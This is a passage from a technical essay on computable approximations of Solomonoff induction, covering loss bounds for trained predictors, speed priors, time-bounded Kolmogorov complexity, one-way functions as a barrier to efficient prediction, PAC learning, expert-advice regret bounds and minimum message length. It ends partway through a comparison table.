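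Each altered prediction adds at most 1 bit to the divergence, and only on a history with a probability of at most $q$. $N$ alterations therefore add at most $qN$ bits in total, so an allowance of $\eta$ bits permits $N = \lfloor\eta/q\rfloor$ of them. If $q = 2^{-20}$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the predictor can guess blindly for 10,485 steps. When the source is this one, the predictor makes all of those guesses, each with a squared error of 1/2, so the total is at least 5,242. The upper limit of 7,900 is therefore not far from the worst possible total when the opening is about as improbable as the source.

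In the universal mixture, many programs can print the same opening, so $q$ might be much larger than the weight of the source. To prevent this, Li and Teng use openings that consist of $m$ 1s, a 0, and $m$ more bits, chosen so that the whole opening has no description shorter than $m$ bits. The initial 1s announce how long the opening is, so no opening is the beginning of another, and each one's probability is then at most a constant times $2^{-K}$. For any $\eta$, however small, infinitely many sources allow an error of order

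$$K(\mu) + \eta\,2^{K(\mu)}.$$

Each of these sources needs its own spoiled predictor, because a single predictor that failed this badly on many sources would have a higher average loss. The theorem shows that a low average loss cannot rule out such predictors, but it does not imply that training produces them.

No computable predictor can stay within $\eta$ of the universal mixture on sequences of every length. If one did, its total error would be finite on every computable source, but Putnam's argument gives a computable sequence on which its squared error is at least 1/2 at every step. A trained network can therefore stay within $\eta$ only up to some fixed length, and the divergence must eventually grow without limit. This growth can be extremely slow. The diagonal sequence of a one-megabyte predictor may have a weight of only about $2^{-8{,}000{,}000}$, so the average loss that Putnam's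 argument alone guarantees is far too small to notice.

### Changing which sources matter

People rarely care about sources in exactly the proportions used for training. Suppose they replace the weights $w$ with new weights $w'$, and that no source becomes more than $C$ times as heavy as before. Li and Teng prove that the average error under the new weights exceeds that of the best predictor for those weights by at most

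$$\ln 2\left(\sqrt{\log_2 C} + \sqrt{C\eta}\right)^2.$$

If the weights stay the same, $C = 1$ and we recover the result for the average source. If all the new weight goes to one source, $C = 1/w$ and we get the single-source limit. In an intermediate case with $C = 1{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the extra error is at most about 28.

For a group of similar sources, only the group's total weight matters. A million sources, each with weight $2^{-40}$, have a combined weight of about $2^{-20}$. For any one of them, $\eta/w$ is about 11 billion, but their average extra error is at most about 7,900. A rare task therefore has a better guarantee on average if it belongs to a large family.

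One can also give the family more weight in the training data. If 10% of the new training sequences come from it, then $C$ is at most 10, and the limit on its extra error drops from 7,900 to 3.2. In exchange, the limit on the average over the original sources rises slightly, from 0.007 to 0.17. Both new limits assume that the network gets within 0.01 bits of the new mixture, which may be harder than getting that close to the old one. The same calculation applies to fine-tuning, the further training of a finished network on a particular task, when the trainer mixes in some of the original data to prevent forgetting.

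Li and Teng take the theorem as support for mixing real data with the output of random programs. The theorem supports adding real data to that output if the aim is to predict real data well. Adding the output of random programs to real data improves the guarantee for sources poorly represented in the real data, but slightly weakens the guarantee for the real data.

The theorem also makes the choice of universal machine important again. If changing the machine alters the complexity of every source by at most $c$ bits, the weights change by a factor of at most $4^c$. This affects the exact mixture's limit only through $\log_2 C$, which is $2c$. An approximation's limit also includes a term of up to $4^c\eta$. With $c = 10$, the factor is $2^{20}$ and the limit is again 7,900 instead of 13.9. With $c = 100$, $\eta$ would have to be below about $10^{-60}$ to keep $4^c\eta$ under 1. Sterkenburg's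 complaint was that almost anything counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction. Fixing a machine and measuring $\eta$ does separate good approximations from bad ones, but a predictor that is an excellent approximation for one machine may have no useful guarantee for another.

Two changes to training might protect rare sources. If the training sequences come with labels for broad categories, the trainer can minimize the largest gap in any category instead of the overall average. The network doesn't need the labels after training. Alternatively, training can minimize the average squared log loss of whole sequences, which penalizes rare large losses more heavily. This replaces $\eta/w$ with $\sqrt{\eta/w}$ plus a term that grows like the logarithm of the sequence length. In the example, 10,486 becomes 102 plus that term. But $\eta$ then measures the excess squared loss, so an $\eta$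 of 0.01 no longer means the same thing.

### Learning from a finite sample

So far we have taken $\eta$ as given. A real network has to learn to approximate the mixture from $m$ training sequences of length $n$. Its divergence from the mixture then has three parts: the best network of its kind may not match the mixture, the training procedure may not find the best network, and the sample may be unrepresentative. Li and Teng show that the probability that the third part exceeds any fixed amount falls exponentially as $m$ grows.

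The expected divergence can still be infinite for every $m$. Suppose the data are single tosses of a fair coin, and the learner chooses between "always 0" and a predictor that assigns probability 1/4 to a 1. If all $m$ training tosses are 0s, the learner chooses "always 0", and its loss is infinite when a 1 turns up. Such a sample has probability $2^{-m}$, or one in 1,024 for ten tosses, but any positive chance of an infinite loss makes the expected loss infinite.

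Squared error avoids this problem because no single prediction can have a squared error above 2. Li and Teng show that their theorems still hold, with slightly different constants, if $\eta$ limits the squared distance from the mixture instead of the KL divergence. The expected contribution of the sample is then at most

$$C' n\, e^{-c'm},$$

where $C'$ and $c'$ depend on the mixture and on $n$. The result shows that learning from samples is compatible with the theory, but it says little about real training runs. In the proof, $c'$ is at most twice the square of the smallest probability that the mixture gives to any possible sequence. For 256 bits that can all occur, this probability is at most $2^{-256}$, so the exponential would only begin to shrink after more than $10^{150}$ training sequences. Grau-Moya and colleagues used 64 million. The result also assumes test sequences of the same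 length as the training sequences, so it does not cover the case in which the transformers failed.

### What success on synthetic data is worth

The experiments with Markov sources and changing coins are good evidence that ordinary training can produce something very close to an exact Bayesian mixture, without a search through hypotheses at prediction time. This was not obvious beforehand. The evidence concerns averages over sources drawn in the same way as the training data. With $\eta = 0.01$ and 256-bit sequences, the theorem does not rule out a predictor that guesses blindly throughout a deterministic sequence if the source's weight is below about one in 10,000.

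For the universal mixture, the evidence is weaker because nobody has measured $\eta$, which would require knowing the mixture's own average loss. Training data are also scarce for all but the shortest programs. A particular program of eleven instructions comes up about once in two billion draws, so a run of 64 million sequences will probably never include it. The network may still predict that program's output well by generalizing from other programs, but the theorem about the best possible average loss does not guarantee that it will. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes the related objection that low log loss does not establish that a network weights programs of length $L$ by $2^{-L}$.

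Genewein and colleagues are more optimistic. They see large language models as among the most practical approximations of Solomonoff induction so far, and expect the gap to shrink as networks grow. They divide a network's loss on a source into the source's own randomness, the universal mixture's divergence from the source, and the network's divergence from the mixture. The last term should average the network's extra loss over data from the source, but the divergence averages it over data from the mixture. For a source with weight $w$ in the mixture, the two averages can differ by a factor of about $1/w$, so the gap on a particular task may stay large while the gap averaged over the mixture shrinks.

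In compression tests from the same review, transformers trained on text got better at compressing text but worse at compressing recorded speech as they grew from 800,000 to 3.2 million parameters. Compressed text shrank from 21.7% of its original size to 17.0%, while compressed speech grew from 131% to 228%. Giving every byte the same probability would have left the size unchanged. A text-trained model with 70 billion parameters did reduce speech to 21.0% of its original size, compared with 30.3% for a standard audio format. Genewein and colleagues say it is unclear whether such success comes from training data broad enough to cover the new task or from the way the architecture generalizes. Only the first would be approximate Bayesian prediction as the theory describes it. They also cite tests by Falck and others in which large language models broke a rule that every Bayesian predictor obeys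 on data whose order doesn't matter. Under that rule, a predictor's current forecast must equal the average of the forecasts it expects to make after seeing the next item.

The choice of programs matters a great deal when the goal is to predict natural data. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, trained one network to predict the output of programs written by a second network. They rewarded the second for programs that would push the first further in the direction of its recent learning. Neither network trained on natural data, although the researchers used text and DNA to choose some settings. With more computation, the predictor still improved steadily on text, images, speech and music. A network trained on programs drawn from a fixed universal prior improved much more slowly. Li and Teng's theorem suggests one reason. Natural data probably have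 very little weight under such a prior, so a network can imitate the prior's mixture closely on average while learning little about natural data. Most random programs may also simply be too dull to teach a network much.

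## Limiting how long the programs may run

A predictor can avoid the incomputability of the universal mixture by stopping every program at a time limit or giving slow programs less weight. By Putnam's argument, such a predictor cannot learn every computable pattern. It may still learn every pattern that a fast program can produce, and the important question is how much computation this takes.

### A fixed limit on length and time

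The simplest version runs every program of $L$ bits for up to $t$ steps, or up to $2^L t$ steps in total. With 40 bits and a million steps per program, the total is about $10^{18}$ steps, which takes about one second on a machine that performs $10^{18}$ steps per second. But 40 bits is only enough for five characters of text, and with 100 bits the same machine would take 40 billion years.

Part of the original guarantee still holds. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, uses the usual dominance argument to show that the limited mixture's expected total loss exceeds that of any program within the limits by at most that program's length in bits. If the true source is too slow to qualify, the bound depends on the best program within the limits. If that program loses 0.01 bits per symbol more than the source would, the bound rises by 10,000 bits over a million symbols and keeps rising as the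 sequence continues.

The guarantee is therefore useful only if good fast substitutes exist. Bushnaq notes that people predict many real processes fairly well with a practical amount of computing, but admits to not knowing why. Manfred wanted a foundation that would explain this kind of success, and a cut-off on running time doesn't explain it.

Changing the universal machine now affects programs' running time as well as their length. One machine may need on the order of $t\log t$ steps to simulate $t$ steps of another. The guarantee carries over to the new machine if its time limit is long enough, with extra bits added for the simulating program.

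Any fixed limit is also arbitrary. The limits above exclude a 41-bit program even if it is fast and always right, and they exclude a 30-bit program that runs one step over the time limit.

### One bit for each doubling of running time

Levin proposed a trade between length and time. If a program $p$ takes $t(p,x)$ steps to print the string $x$, its cost is

$$|p| + \log_2 t(p,x),$$

and the lowest cost of any program for $x$ is the string's Levin complexity, $Kt(x)$. Each doubling of the running time costs as much as one more bit of program. A 60-bit program that takes $2^{40}$ steps costs 100, while a 75-bit program that takes $2^{20}$ steps costs only 95, so by this measure the longer program is the better explanation.

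One can search for programs in order of cost without setting a limit beforehand. In phase $k$, the search runs every program of length $|p| \le k$ for $2^{k-|p|}$ steps. A program that prints the string first does so in the phase whose number is its cost, rounded up. The first $k$ phases take about $(k-1)\,2^{k+1}$ steps in total. Reaching a cost of 40 takes about $10^{14}$ steps, and each further unit of cost slightly more than doubles the total.

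Jürgen Schmidhuber turned the search into a predictor in 2002. His speed prior gives phase $k$ a weight of $2^{-k}$, and gives each program that prints $x$ in that phase a further weight of $2^{-|p|}$. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that this is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to a simpler formula, and they add a variant of their own:

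$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x) \approx \sum_{p} \frac{2^{-2|p|}}{t(p,x)}, \qquad S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p} \frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)}.$$

Both sums run over the programs that print $x$. Length counts twice in Schmidhuber's version because a long program finishes in a later phase and also has a lower weight within that phase.

Under the variant, the strings that no program can print within $t$ steps have a total weight of at most $1/t$. Printing $n$ symbols takes at least $n$ steps, so the strings of length $n$ have a total weight of at most $1/n$. The variant's loss on even a run of $n$ 1s is therefore at least $\log_2 n$ bits, or about 20 bits for a million symbols. The universal mixture's loss on such a run stays below a fixed limit however long the run gets.

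The upper bound is only a little higher. Suppose a 100-bit program prints the first $n$ symbols in $n^2$ steps. Its weight is $2^{-100}/n^2$, so the variant's total loss is at most $100 + 2\log_2 n$, or 140 bits over a million symbols. A wrong guess costs at least one bit, so there are at most 140 wrong guesses. Filan and colleagues prove that the expected extra loss also grows only logarithmically for random sources, provided that a program can estimate the source's probabilities to within a constant factor in polynomial time. (Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input.)

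Schmidhuber's own prior has no such result for random sources. A record of coin tosses usually has no program much shorter than itself, and because this prior counts a program's length twice, the same proof allows an extra bit of loss on every toss, which guarantees nothing. Filan and colleagues leave open whether his prior predicts random sources well. It is, however, faster to compute.

| | Schmidhuber's prior | The variant |
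|---|---|---|
| Sources it provably predicts | sequences computable in polynomial time | these, and random sources with probabilities estimable in polynomial time |
| Time needed for a string of $n$ symbols | at most exponential in $n$ | at most doubly exponential in $n$ |
| Time needed if a polynomial-time program prints the sequence | polynomial | at most exponential |

The variant is so slow because very long programs can matter if they finish quickly. After $k$ phases, programs longer than $k$ bits could still contribute about $1/k$, while the total weight of the string may be as small as $2^{-n}$. The method in the proof therefore runs about $2^n$ phases, and the work doubles with each phase. With Schmidhuber's prior, the programs not yet found contribute at most $2^{-k}$, so about $2n$ phases are enough.

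Neither prior can be computed in polynomial time on every string. If one could, its diagonal sequence, which is constructed so that the prior errs at every step, would also be computable in polynomial time. The prior would then make only a logarithmic number of errors on that sequence, which is a contradiction. The polynomial entry in the table is also less encouraging than it looks, because the time includes a factor of about $2^{2|p|}$, which is about $10^{60}$ for the 100-bit program above.

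In 1989, Vladimir Vovk found a predictor that runs in polynomial time. It covers sources whose programs run within a time limit fixed in advance and need to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the data's length. For a million symbols this might be 20 bits, which leaves only about a million programs to run. The predictor is fast because it considers so few programs. Filan and colleagues object that it can fail on any source that needs more time than the chosen limit.

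### Fast sources and slower predictors

The diagonal argument shows that a predictor must take longer than some of the sources it learns, but not how much longer. If a source runs for $t$ steps, a predictor that needs $t^2$ or $t^3$ steps would still be useful. Solomonoff suggested a way to look for one in 1964, as Hirahara and Nanashima (2025) point out in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*. He proposed replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a version that ignores slow programs:

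$$K^t(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) \text{ prints } x \text{ within } t \text{ steps}\,\}.$$

Goldberg and colleagues describe the goal as an extrapolation task. An unknown program of at most $s$ bits, which may use random bits, runs for at most $t$ steps and prints $m$ blocks of $n$ bits each. The predictor knows $s$ and $t$. It reads all the blocks before a randomly chosen position and guesses the next one. Because the program may be random, the guess only has to have nearly the right distribution. In at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of cases, the probability of every possible event must be the same for the guess as for the true next block, to within $\varepsilon$. The predictor is efficient if its running time is polynomial in $s$, $t$, $m$, $n$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$.

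A natural replacement for the universal mixture is the time-bounded universal distribution $Q_t$, which Russell Impagliazzo and Levin introduced in 1990. It is the distribution of whatever a universal machine has printed after running for $t$ steps on $t$ random bits. It dominates every source in the task, with an allowance proportional to $s$ bits, so the convergence proof for the unbounded mixture still works.

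Drawing from $Q_t$ is easy, but prediction requires a draw that begins with the data already seen. A predictor could keep drawing until it gets one by chance, but with 300 unpredictable bits of data that would take about $2^{300}$ draws.

Hirahara and Nanashima prove that efficient extrapolation is possible if there is an efficient way to estimate time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity. They assume a randomized polynomial-time algorithm that takes a string $x$ of $N$ bits and a time limit $t$ and, with high probability, returns a number $\tilde K$ with

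$$K(x) \;\le\; \tilde K \;\le\; K^t(x) + O(\log N).$$

Any answer in this range will do, so the algorithm does not have to compute $K(x)$ exactly, which no algorithm can do. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) gives an informal reason to expect a connection with extrapolation: strings with short, fast programs should have many possible continuations and other strings should have few, so counting a string's continuations would measure its complexity.

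The efficient predictor may need far more data than an unlimited one. Leaving aside constant factors, Solomonoff's method solves the task with $s/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$ blocks, which is a million blocks for a source with a 1,000-bit program and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$. The polynomial-time predictor needs about $s\,n^2/(\varepsilon^6\delta^5)$ blocks, up to logarithmic factors, or $10^{14}$ for the same source even if each block is a single bit. A second version needs only a million blocks, but it must be given the total number of blocks in advance, and its running time is $t$ to a power proportional to $1/\delta$. Any predictor needs at least about $s/\varepsilon^2 + s/\delta$ blocks, whatever its running time, so for a fixed $\delta$ the second version uses about as little data as possible. Goldberg and colleagues list as an open problem whether one predictor can match both the second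 version's use of data and the first version's running time.

### Splitting the past into advice and context

The estimator helps because it lets an efficient algorithm run fast computations backwards. Given a typical output of $Q_t$, the algorithm can find a random input that leads to it. If the output is the data so far, the predictor can keep running the machine from that input to generate a continuation.

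An algorithm that succeeds on typical strings from $Q_t$ may still fail on some sources. A source with an $s$-bit program may account for only about $2^{-s}$ of the strings that $Q_t$ produces, so an algorithm that fails on that fraction of them could fail on everything this source prints. (A network trained to imitate a mixture can fail on a rare source for the same reason.) Making the failure rate smaller than $2^{-s}$ takes time exponential in $s$.

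More precisely, the time depends on the computational depth of the data $y$,

$$-\log_2 Q_t(y) - K(y),$$

which is roughly the number of extra bits that the time limit adds to the shortest description. Suppose a source's program contains a table of 1,000 bits and begins by printing it. Suppose also that a much shorter program could compute the table, but only by running for longer than the age of the universe. The printed table then has a depth of nearly 1,000 bits, and conditioning on it could take about $2^{1{,}000}$ steps.

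Hirahara and Nanashima avoid this by dividing the sequence into large blocks and treating all the blocks before the current one as advice, which the programs can read but do not have to reproduce. The predictor conditions only on the context, which is the part of the current block it has already seen. In the example, a program that needs the table in a later block can copy it from the advice, so the table no longer adds to the depth.

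The method relies on a chain rule. Measure the depth of each block with the earlier blocks as advice. Under the theorem's assumption, these depths add up to at most the depth of the whole sequence plus a term proportional to $\log t$ for each block. The depth of the whole sequence is almost always at most proportional to $s$, so with at least $s/\log_2 t$ blocks, the average depth per block is at most proportional to $\log t$. Since $2^{\log_2 t} = t$, conditioning usually takes polynomial time. The predictor can give up on the few blocks that take longer.

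Using the entire past as advice would be even faster, but nothing would then favor the programs that make good use of it, and a random program would probably ignore it. The predictor needs the context to find out which programs to trust, and this adds a loss proportional to $\log t$ in every block. Longer blocks spread this loss over more symbols. If the source runs for a billion steps, $\log_2 t$ is about 30. With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, the proof requires a loss of about $\varepsilon^2\delta = 0.001$ bits per symbol, which takes blocks of about 30,000 symbols. A source with a 1,000-bit program needs about 33 of these blocks, which gives the total of a million symbols, again without constant factors.

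The chain rule can fail if some computations are hard to reverse. Suppose a one-to-one function $f$ is easy to compute, but nobody can invert it faster than by guessing. Let a sequence consist of $f(k)$ followed by $k$, where $k$ is a random 256-bit string. A fast program can print both parts from $k$, so describing them together takes about 256 bits. Describing them one after the other takes about 512 bits, because $f(k)$ doesn't help a fast program print $k$.

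### A secret key of 256 bits

Such functions also hinder efficient prediction by any method. A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short random key into a long string of bits. It is secure if no efficient test can tell its output from coin tosses. Suppose a secure generator has a 10,000-bit program and turns a secret 256-bit key into a million bits of output.

The universal mixture includes the program made up of the generator and the right key, so its total loss is at most about 10,256 bits. If only the key were unknown, the loss would be at most 256 bits. The mixture would lose about one bit on each of the first 256 symbols, and then predict almost perfectly because hardly any wrong keys would still fit the data. An ordinary computer could do the same by trying every key, but at $10^{18}$ keys per second this would take more than $10^{51}$ years.

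An efficient predictor, by contrast, loses about one bit per symbol for as long as the output continues. We can show this by running the predictor on a million bits and testing whether its total loss is at least 20 bits less than a million. On real coin tosses, any predictor passes this test with probability at most $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. If it passed noticeably more often on the generator's output, the test would distinguish that output from coin tosses, and the generator would not be secure. So the predictor loses more than 999,980 bits, except with a probability of about one in a million.

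This source is one of those in the extrapolation task, because a short, fast program can draw the key at random and then run the generator. Once the output is much longer than the key, the past almost completely determines the next bit. An efficient predictor still gives it a probability of about one half, so its error is close to 1/2 at nearly every position. (Strictly, security is a statement about keys of increasing length, since a predictor with enough time can always search through keys of one fixed length.)

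The obstacle is more serious than Putnam's because, unlike a diagonal sequence, a single secure generator defeats all efficient predictors and runs far faster than they do.

The estimator that Hirahara and Nanashima assume would break this generator, because the million-bit output has a time-bounded complexity of at most about 10,256 bits, while almost all strings of that length have a complexity close to a million bits. Their theorem therefore applies only if secure generators do not exist.

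### Whether one-way functions exist

Secure pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. If one-way functions exist, then no efficient predictor succeeds on all efficient sources.

Most specialists believe that one-way functions exist, but nobody has proved it. As of October 2026, Goldberg and colleagues still list whether secure cryptography is possible among the basic open questions of computer science. A proof that one-way functions exist would also settle the P versus NP problem, by showing that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but cannot be found efficiently.

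The obstacle remains even if we ask for less than full extrapolation. Goldberg and colleagues order five learning tasks from hardest to easiest, starting with extrapolation. An efficient extrapolator could also learn to imitate any efficiently generated distribution from independent samples, and so on down to the easiest task, guessing the outputs of a typical small circuit slightly better than by chance. Even an efficient method for this easiest task would break every one-way function.

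Prediction looks much more feasible if one-way functions do not exist. Impagliazzo used the name Pessiland for a hypothetical world in which NP problems are hard on typical inputs but there are no one-way functions, so people have neither fast algorithms for these problems nor secure cryptography. *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2023) constructs strong learning algorithms that would work in such a world.

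The impossibility result is compatible with the success of machine learning because it concerns methods that work on every source a fast program can produce. Goldberg and colleagues point out that the methods in practical use are not guaranteed to do this, and that narrower tasks are more likely to have efficient solutions. A weather model, for example, does not have to predict encrypted files.

### Sources that remain predictable

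A predictor may not need to predict everything about the source. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner that sees a series of items and has to predict only a yes-or-no label for each. An unknown polynomial-time process generates the items, and a fixed rule from a known class supplies the labels. For example, the items might be numbers from a secure generator, and each label might show whether the number exceeds an unknown threshold. The learner can narrow down the threshold even though it can't predict the numbers.

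They prove that a single algorithm can learn to label the items from every such process, with its share of errors going to zero. The class of rules must have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of items that its rules can label in every possible way. The class of thresholds, for example, has a VC dimension of 1. The algorithm draws complete sample sequences from a time-bounded universal distribution and uses them to judge which items are likely to appear.

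This guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. If the process has a complexity of $k$ bits, the bound on the number of errors in $T$ labels includes a term of about

$$\frac{kT}{\log_2(1+N/T)},$$

where $N$ is the number of samples. With $k = 100$, this term is smaller than $T$ only if there are more than $2^{100}$ samples per label. Voitovych and colleagues also prove that this trade-off between samples and accuracy is essentially unavoidable for a learner that can draw only complete sequences.

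The bound is much better if the learner can draw samples that continue the items seen so far. For thresholds, the learner then makes at most $\sqrt{T(1+k)}$ more errors than the best rule, up to a constant factor. Ignoring that factor, this is about 10,000 extra errors for $k = 100$ and a million labels, or 1% of the labels. The labels also no longer have to follow a rule in the class exactly. But if one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can draw such continuations from the universal distribution, for the same reason that none can predict the secure generator.

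For some families of sources, it can. In a linear dynamical system, the next state is a fixed matrix times the current state, plus random noise. Voitovych and colleagues construct one simulator that approximates all such systems of a given size, as long as the matrix has bounded entries and does not make the state grow exponentially. A learner can efficiently draw continuations from this simulator without knowing the matrix. The method works even if the influence of the starting state never fades, whereas earlier methods required observations far apart in time to be nearly independent. Voitovych and colleagues prove a similar result for Glauber dynamics, a random process that physicists use to model large systems of interacting parts.

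Hirahara and Nanashima ask more generally which sources an efficient predictor can handle. They divide a binary sequence into blocks of a fixed length and describe each block with a time-limited program that can read the earlier blocks. They call a source compressible if the average total length of these descriptions exceeds the source's entropy (its unavoidable average log loss) by only a small amount per symbol. They prove, without any unproven assumption, that an efficient predictor can get close to the true probabilities of the next bit in almost all cases if and only if the source is compressible. The source with the secret key is not compressible, because its entropy is at most 256 bits while the descriptions take about a million.

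The same theorem provides a family of polynomial-time predictors. If some efficient predictor reaches a given accuracy on a source, then so does a member of the family. However, the power of $n$ and the constant factors in that member's running time can depend on the source. For example, a method that draws programs at random needs about $2^{1{,}000}$ draws to find an efficient predictor with a 1,000-bit program. Hirahara and Nanashima acknowledge that their algorithm may be too slow for practical use.

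## Guarantees relative to the best available model

A predictor can be guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best model it can use, whatever generates the data, so none of the models has to be true. Solomonoff induction's regret bound already has this form, but it compares the predictor with all computable predictors, so no computer can achieve it. Limiting the comparison to a smaller set of models makes this kind of guarantee practical. Manfred later conceded that minimum message length and PAC learning already addressed much of the problem. This is fair for the part about imperfect models, but much less true of the parts about time series and limited computing time.

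### Learning from independent examples

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The learner sees $m$ examples, each an item with a label, such as an email and whether it is spam. The examples are drawn independently from one unknown distribution. A model gives every item a label, and its true error is the probability that it mislabels a new example. The learner picks a model from a finite class $H$. The goal is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen model has a true error of at most $\varepsilon$.

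Suppose that some model in the class is perfect. The learner can then pick any model that has made no mistakes, and the only danger is a bad model that has been lucky. A model with a true error above $\varepsilon$ labels all $m$ examples correctly with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most $|H|$ such models, so the chance that any of them survives is at most $|H|\,e^{-\varepsilon m}$. This is no more than $\delta$ if

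$$m \ge \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

There are $2^{100}$ models of 100 bits, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 69.3. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, about 1,480 examples are enough. Making the models ten bits longer multiplies their number by 1,024 but raises the number of examples needed by only about 139.

If no model is perfect, the learner picks the one with the lowest measured error, and the problem becomes agnostic learning. By Hoeffding's inequality, one model's measured error differs from its true error by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 m}$. Multiplying by the number of models as before gives

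$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2|H|) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2},$$

or about 14,900 examples for the same numbers. Every model's measured error is then within 0.05 of its true error. The best-fitting model may look 0.05 better than it is, and the best model may look 0.05 worse than it is, so the learner's choice is within 0.10 of the best. On average it does better than this. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give a bound of $\sqrt{\ln|H|/(2m)}$ on the expected gap, which is 0.048 here.

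The agnostic case needs ten times as much data because one mistake no longer rules a model out. When some model is perfect, the learner can discard any other model at its first mistake, which a model with a 5% error rate makes after 20 examples on average. In the agnostic case, the learner has to measure error rates to tell 30% from 35%, and the random fluctuation in a measured rate shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{m}$. Halving $\varepsilon$ therefore quadruples the number of examples, whereas it only doubles the number when some model is perfect. With so many models, some will also have measured error rates far below their true ones by chance. After 1,480 examples, the agnostic argument guarantees only that measured error rates are within 0.16 of the true ones.

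This is close to what Manfred wanted, since it works for a known reason, doesn't need a true model and specifies how many examples are needed. But it assumes the examples are independent. *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction* acknowledges that PAC learning uses randomly sampled examples rather than a time series, and fifty years of daily stock prices are a single history, not 12,500 independent draws. The learner must also search the whole class. At $10^{18}$ models per second, checking $2^{100}$ models would take 40,000 years, and if one-way functions exist, some classes have no efficient alternative to this search.

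The argument so far counts models without asking whether they are simple. To favour short ones, divide the permitted failure chance $\delta$ unequally, giving a model of $L$ bits a share of $2^{-L}$. (The shares add up to at most 1 if no model's code is the beginning of another's.) With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model then satisfies

$$|\text{measured error} - \text{true error}| \le \sqrt{\frac{L\ln 2 + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

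After 14,900 examples, the right side is 0.025 for a 20-bit model and 0.15 for a 1,000-bit one. This is a version of what Goldberg and colleagues call model compression, the principle that a short hypothesis fitting the labels is unlikely to generalize badly. The learner can use any code fixed before seeing the data, even one that gives the shortest names to the strangest models. Short models are therefore easier to test reliably, but they aren't necessarily more likely to be right.

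### Choosing among experts

Prediction with expert advice drops the assumption of independence. The $N$ experts can be any prediction rules. In each of $T$ rounds, every expert makes a prediction, the predictor makes its own, and each then receives a loss between 0 and 1. The aim is a total loss close to that of the best expert.

The simplest strategy, which Rathmanner and Hutter call "follow the leader", is to copy whichever expert has done best so far. But if one expert always predicts 1, the other always predicts 0, and each outcome contradicts the current leader, the follower is wrong in every round, even though one of the two experts is right at least half the time. Any rule that makes a definite guess has this weakness, because each outcome can be chosen to contradict the guess, as in Putnam's argument.

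The remedy is to choose an expert at random, with a probability proportional to

$$e^{-\eta L_i},$$

where $L_i$ is expert $i$'s total loss so far and $\eta$ is a learning rate. This is the slowed-down Bayesian updating that Grünwald and van Ommen used, with an arbitrary loss in place of log loss. An adversary may know the probabilities when choosing the outcome, but not which expert the predictor is about to pick.

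To see why this works, add up $e^{-\eta L_i}$ over all experts. The sum starts at $N$. At the end it is at least $e^{-\eta L^*}$, where $L^*$ is the best expert's total loss. In each round it shrinks by a factor that depends on how badly the experts did, and a lemma of Hoeffding's shows that this factor is at most $e^{-\eta\ell + \eta^2/8}$, where $\ell$ is the predictor's expected loss in that round. Write $\hat L$ for the predictor's total expected loss. Then

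$$e^{-\eta L^*} \le N e^{-\eta \hat L + \eta^2 T/8}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat L - L^* \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

Setting $\eta = \sqrt{8\ln N/T}$ makes the right side $\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$. If $T$ is unknown, the predictor can restart with a longer horizon each time the current one ends, which raises the bound by a constant factor.

With two experts and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 59 extra mistakes. No method can guarantee far fewer. If the outcomes are coin tosses, every predictor makes 5,000 mistakes on average, while whichever of "always 1" and "always 0" turns out better makes about 40 fewer on average.

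Per round, the regret is at most $\sqrt{\ln N/(2T)}$, the same formula as the expected gap for independent examples. So 14,900 rounds with $2^{100}$ experts again give 0.048, and the bound is no weaker without independence. But with independent examples, a model that is good now will stay good, whereas the regret bound covers only the rounds that have happened, and the best expert so far may do badly in later ones.

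Under log loss, the regret stays below a constant because the extra $\eta^2/8$ per round disappears. With $\eta = 1$ and natural logarithms, $e^{-\text{loss}}$ is the probability that a forecaster gave to the outcome. Each round therefore multiplies the sum of the experts' weights by exactly the probability that the mixture gave to the outcome, which is $e^{-\text{loss}}$ for the mixture.

For Manfred's stock market, suppose that 1,000 forecasting methods each guess whether a share will rise or fall on 12,500 trading days. A predictor could easily run them all, and on average it would make at most about 208 more wrong guesses than the best of them. But a method that is right 51% of the time makes only 125 fewer mistakes than a coin. If that is the best method available, the bound allows the predictor to do worse than the coin. Ruling that out would take about 138 years of daily prices.

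### Charging for errors in bits

Minimum message length and minimum description length put a model's size and its errors on the same scale. Chris Wallace and David Boulton proposed the former in 1968, with an explicit prior over models. Jorma Rissanen proposed the latter in 1978, and his followers look for codes that work well without a prior. In the basic version of both, one sends the data in two parts, a description of a model $H$ followed by the data encoded with its help, and picks the model that minimizes

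$$L(H) - \log_2 P(x\,|\,H).$$

Here $L(H)$ is the length of the model in bits, and the other term is its log loss on the data.

Suppose there are four models of a binary record. One is a fair coin, whose length we can ignore. The others are 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 bits long, and they mispredict 10%, 1% and none of the symbols. The table gives the total number of bits for records of different lengths.

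| Model | 10,000 symbols | 100,000 symbols | 1 million symbols | 10 million symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| 5,000 bits, 10% errors | **9,700** | **51,900** | 474,000 | 4,695,000 |
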